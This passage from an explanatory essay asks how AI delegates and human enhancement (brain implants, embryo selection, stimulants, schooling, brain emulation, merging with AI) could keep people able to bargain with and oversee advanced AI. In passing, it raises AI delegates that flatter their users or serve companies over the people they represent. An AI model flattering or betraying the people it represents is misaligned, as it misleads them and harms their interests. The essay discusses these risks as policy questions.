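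People also need to be able to switch delegates without starting again. EU law lets them transfer the personal data they gave one company to another, but regulators interpret this right as excluding what the first company inferred from that data. A new delegate might therefore know much less about them. Habermolt keeps each user's notes as text that the user can edit, and it accepts agents from outside the site. But switching offers little protection if every model has the same bias, or if people choose the delegate that flatters them most.

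Finally, institutions must be required to listen. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. US agencies generally have to answer significant points in public comments, but they need not do what most commenters want. If AI delegates can write millions of comments, agencies will probably use AI to summarise them, and whoever controls the summary will gain influence.

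A council could verify that each delegate represents one resident, and the law could require the council to answer objections with reasons. For a few large decisions, such as doubling the mill's use of the river, the law could make the residents' vote binding.

### The four tests

AI delegates give knowledge and bargaining skill to individuals, including those who own no capital. They can also help people act together, for example by finding out within an hour how many residents would join a boycott. But they cannot replace lost leverage. If the mill would lose $10 million without the residents' consent, their delegates can bargain over that sum, but if it needs no consent, even an excellent negotiator has nothing to offer. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether people would heed an AI's advice, but people also need leverage for good advice to help them.

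Courts would have to enforce AI delegates' loyalty to the people they represent, even against powerful AI companies, and officials would have to stop anyone from inventing voters. A register linking every delegate to a real person could prevent fake voters, but it could also show the government what each citizen thinks. Keeping identity checks separate from the record of people's views would reduce that danger.

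A person can gain immediately from using a delegate even if nobody else has one, which puts pressure on everyone else to get one. A company that makes loyal delegates may lose commissions to less scrupulous rivals unless the law requires all companies to make theirs loyal. A country could apply such a law to every delegate sold to its residents, wherever the maker is based, although some makers might stay out of a small market.

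A person can dismiss a delegate instantly but may not be able to undo the contracts it has signed. Most US states let people cancel a contract that resulted from their own mistake in dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. According to Loyal Agent Evals, a company's terms cannot remove this right. But lawmakers wrote it for errors such as mistyped orders, and it may not cover a bad deal that a person's own delegate made. A law could require a waiting period before large contracts take effect, but this would help only people who still understood their affairs well enough to recognize a bad deal.

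## Enhancing human abilities

People who rely on an AI delegate still have to recognise a bad deal, and this gets harder as deals grow more complicated. Brain implants, genetic selection, drugs or training might improve people's abilities. Running copies of human brains on computers is a more distant possibility.

Supporters hope that enhancement will keep people useful to employers, or at least able to understand and oversee AI. Staying useful is much harder. An engineer at a mill keeps her job only if she costs less than an AI system that does the same work and keeps improving. To oversee that system, she only has to judge whether its plans are sound, which is often easier than making them. A town could also manage with a few capable overseers, but workers would keep their leverage only if most adults stayed useful.

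Even a large improvement might add little to that leverage. In Restrepo's model, pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace a worker, so doubling everyone's abilities would double their pay. But if workers had received 1% of all income, their share would rise to about 2%, and doubling the world's compute would bring it back to 1%.

### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into words or commands. The best results come from people who have lost the ability to speak or move. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates which sounds he is attempting, and a language model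 picks the most likely words.

He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the system got over 99% of the words right. Everyday conversation was harder. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct without any edits, and fixed another 13% himself.

Other systems are somewhat faster. bdnews24.com's *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) mentions one that averaged 78 words a minute. In Shanghai, a woman with ALS produced about 110 Mandarin characters a minute by speaking silently, with over 90% accuracy, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have turned brain signals directly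 into a voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that 94% of the words were intelligible, but that figure comes from a reanalysis and the system still needs real-time testing.

Few people have such implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has worked with just over 30 participants. In November 2026 US regulators let it begin a trial that could support an application to sell its device, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

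Healthy people would currently be slower using a brain-computer interface than speaking, typing or using a mouse. People comfortably follow a speaker at 160 words a minute, twice the rate of the fastest of these interfaces. A paralysed man typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, while smartphone users average 36, according to Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*. Devices that avoid surgery do worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse conveyed at least ten times as much information per second as a headband.

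### Ten bits a second

Better implants may not help much if people's thoughts are the slow part. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. An advanced typist produces two words a second, at about five characters each. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

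2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

By the same calculation, the man with ALS conveys just under 5.

Slow movement doesn't seem to explain the limit of roughly 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and one record holder memorized the whole arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds. That is about 12 bits a second, with hardly any movement. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so 10 is only a rough average.

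Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people have "a bandwidth problem" and cannot communicate fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would send a computer about 10 bits a second through any implant, so they suggest he use a telephone instead.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits. But he argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to extract a little meaning, much as a camera needs many pixels to read a licence plate. He adds that patients want to see and move again, which takes far more data than giving orders. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they aren't evidence that healthy people could direct AI any faster.

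The limit might be less firm than it looks, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open the possibility that plans form faster in the brain than people can express them, but expects the time people need to form and confirm an intention to limit large gains.

The speed of a person's output hardly matters for oversight. If an engineer studies a request for two minutes and then takes one second to click "approve", an implant that removed the click would save her less than 1% of her time. To save more time, she would need to understand the request faster, and nobody has shown that an implant can help with that.

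### Embryos, drugs and schooling

Genetic selection aims at understanding more directly. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and a clinic can score each one by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain from choosing the highest score is

gain = k × S

S is the standard deviation of predicted ability among sibling embryos, and k is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically stands above the average. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set S at 7.5 IQ points, assuming that scientists could read all the relevant genetic effects. With ten embryos, k is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. With a hundred embryos, the gain is only about 19 points, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

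Real genetic scores predict much less. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. In 2024 The Guardian reported that a US company, Heliospect, was advertising a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, a claim no one can check yet because its customers' children are too young.

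Selection would also reach few people. IVF accounted for about 2.6% of US births in 2023, so if each of those babies gained 2.5 points, the average for all newborns would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

Stimulants improve adults' mental performance only slightly. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that single doses of modafinil and methylphenidate raised healthy people's test results by 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, equivalent to two or three IQ points. Stimulants may also harm judgement. When Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers such drugs in a 2023 experiment, they worked harder on a difficult packing puzzle but chose worse moves.

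Ordinary schooling has a better record. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by one to five points. School also teaches subject knowledge, which an overseer needs at least as much as a high IQ. But training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from faulty AI advice, so an overseer also needs an independent way to check the AI's suggestions.

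### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world with many such copies, which he called "ems." Ems can copy themselves, so competition pushes their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. Most are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Human minds remain useful in this world as ems, but nearly all living people are unemployed because they cannot compete, and they live on whatever capital they own.

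Brain emulation could do more for oversight than other kinds of enhancement, because no other kind comes close to matching the speed of AI. Hanson's typical em, or emulated person, thinks about a thousand times as fast as a biological human, so it could do a check that takes a human two minutes in about an eighth of a second. But whoever owned the hardware could pause, copy or delete the em, which would make it a poor guardian of anyone else's interests.

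Brain mapping is a long way from this. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. The same year, another team mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the images. At that rate a whole brain would take over a million petabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each cell behaves. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986 and still have not fully reproduced what the worm does.

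### Twenty years against a few months

| Method | Evidence so far | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year | Within years |
| Stimulants | The equivalent of 2 or 3 IQ points | Within hours, until they wear off |
| Brain implants | Up to 78 words a minute, slower than speech | Now for some paralysed patients, at an unknown date for others |
| Embryo selection | An estimated 2.5 IQ points | From the late 2040s |
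| Brain emulation | A map of a fly's brain | Unknown |

A child born in 2027 from a selected embryo will not turn 20 until 2047, while AI systems improve markedly within months by METR's measure. AI might speed up neuroscience and genetics, but the AI that made such discoveries would already be hard for unenhanced people to oversee, so the enhancements would arrive after people first needed them. Enhancement makes more sense alongside limits that slow AI down and give enhancement time to work.

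### The case for merging with AI

Some advocates want to join people to AI so that neither leaves the other behind. Musk has described Neuralink's purpose as letting people be "symbiotic with AI". In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman compared people and superhuman AI to two species that both want to dominate. He argued that merging was probably the best outcome because it would put them on the same team.

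Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing a brain interface that uses ultrasound and does not require brain surgery. Investors put in about $250 million in January 2026. *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the largest investor was OpenAI, which Altman also runs. OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), presents brain interfaces as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI".

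Merging with AI, however, would give people power only if the AI part pursued what they wanted. A direct connection to an AI does not make it share their goals. Getting it to do so is the alignment problem, which a merger was supposed to make less dangerous.

It is also unclear who would be deciding. Jiang points out that a brain contains many half-formed words and impulses that the person would reject. In his view, a signal counts as the person's own expression only once they have selected and authorised it. Today's speech implants already rely on a language model to fill in likely words. The man with ALS could correct the result because he knew what he had meant to say, but this would be harder if the machine had also suggested the thought.

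A person can make few of the decisions and still keep control. A manager decides little of what a company does each day, but she stays in charge if the staff change course when she changes her mind. By the same standard, a person with a built-in AI keeps decision power if they can form new aims, the AI follows those aims, and they can switch it off. Someone who consults an outside AI adviser can close the laptop and think alone. The more seamlessly a person merges with an AI, the harder it is to think without it, and someone who cannot tell the AI's suggestions from their own ideas has no way of knowing that they should think without it.

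### Access, pressure and dependence

Enhancement could widen inequality if wealthy families get it first and their children then earn more. Prices may fall, as they did for glasses and computers, but a public health system would have to decide whether to pay for enhancing people who are not ill.

People might also feel forced to take part. If one engineer at the mill gets an implant that makes her faster, her colleagues may need one to keep their jobs. Once they have all had the operation, none of them has an advantage over the others.

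Users of an implant would depend on its maker for repairs and updates. Noland Arbaugh, who became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024, uses his implant to move a cursor, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. Within weeks most of its electrode threads had slipped out of place, and he regained control because the company rewrote its software. But the main companies behind retinal implants went out of business, and Zheng and Meister note that people still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes. A company that supplied both the implant and the AI connected to it would have an unusually strong hold over its customers.

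### The four tests

Someone with rare abilities can bargain for higher pay, but only until AI offers the same abilities for less. Better understanding could stay valuable for longer, because a town overseer who spots a flaw in a local mill's plan helps the town even if she could not have written the plan herself. To get the flaw fixed, she still needs a veto, a vote or an official who will listen, and enhancing her abilities does not give her any of these.

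People would stay useful only if AI remained expensive or improved slowly. People could still oversee AI if it became cheap, but companies would have to show overseers what their systems do. Smarter evaluators at METR, for example, still could not have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If people used implants, courts would also have to stop employers, governments and manufacturers from reading or altering what passes through the implants.

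If only one country allowed enhancement, it would probably gain from it, which makes restrictions hard to maintain. British clinics, for example, are not allowed to select embryos for intelligence, but couples can travel to the United States, where no federal law forbids it. Training overseers costs a country little, though a firm that pays for the training may lose the overseers it trains to a rival.

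Stimulants wear off, and surgeons can remove implants, though the user may then lose a job that requires one. Embryo selection is irreversible, and the child has no say in it. Relying on a few enhanced overseers might also leave a town with nobody else who understands the AI well enough to judge their work or replace them.
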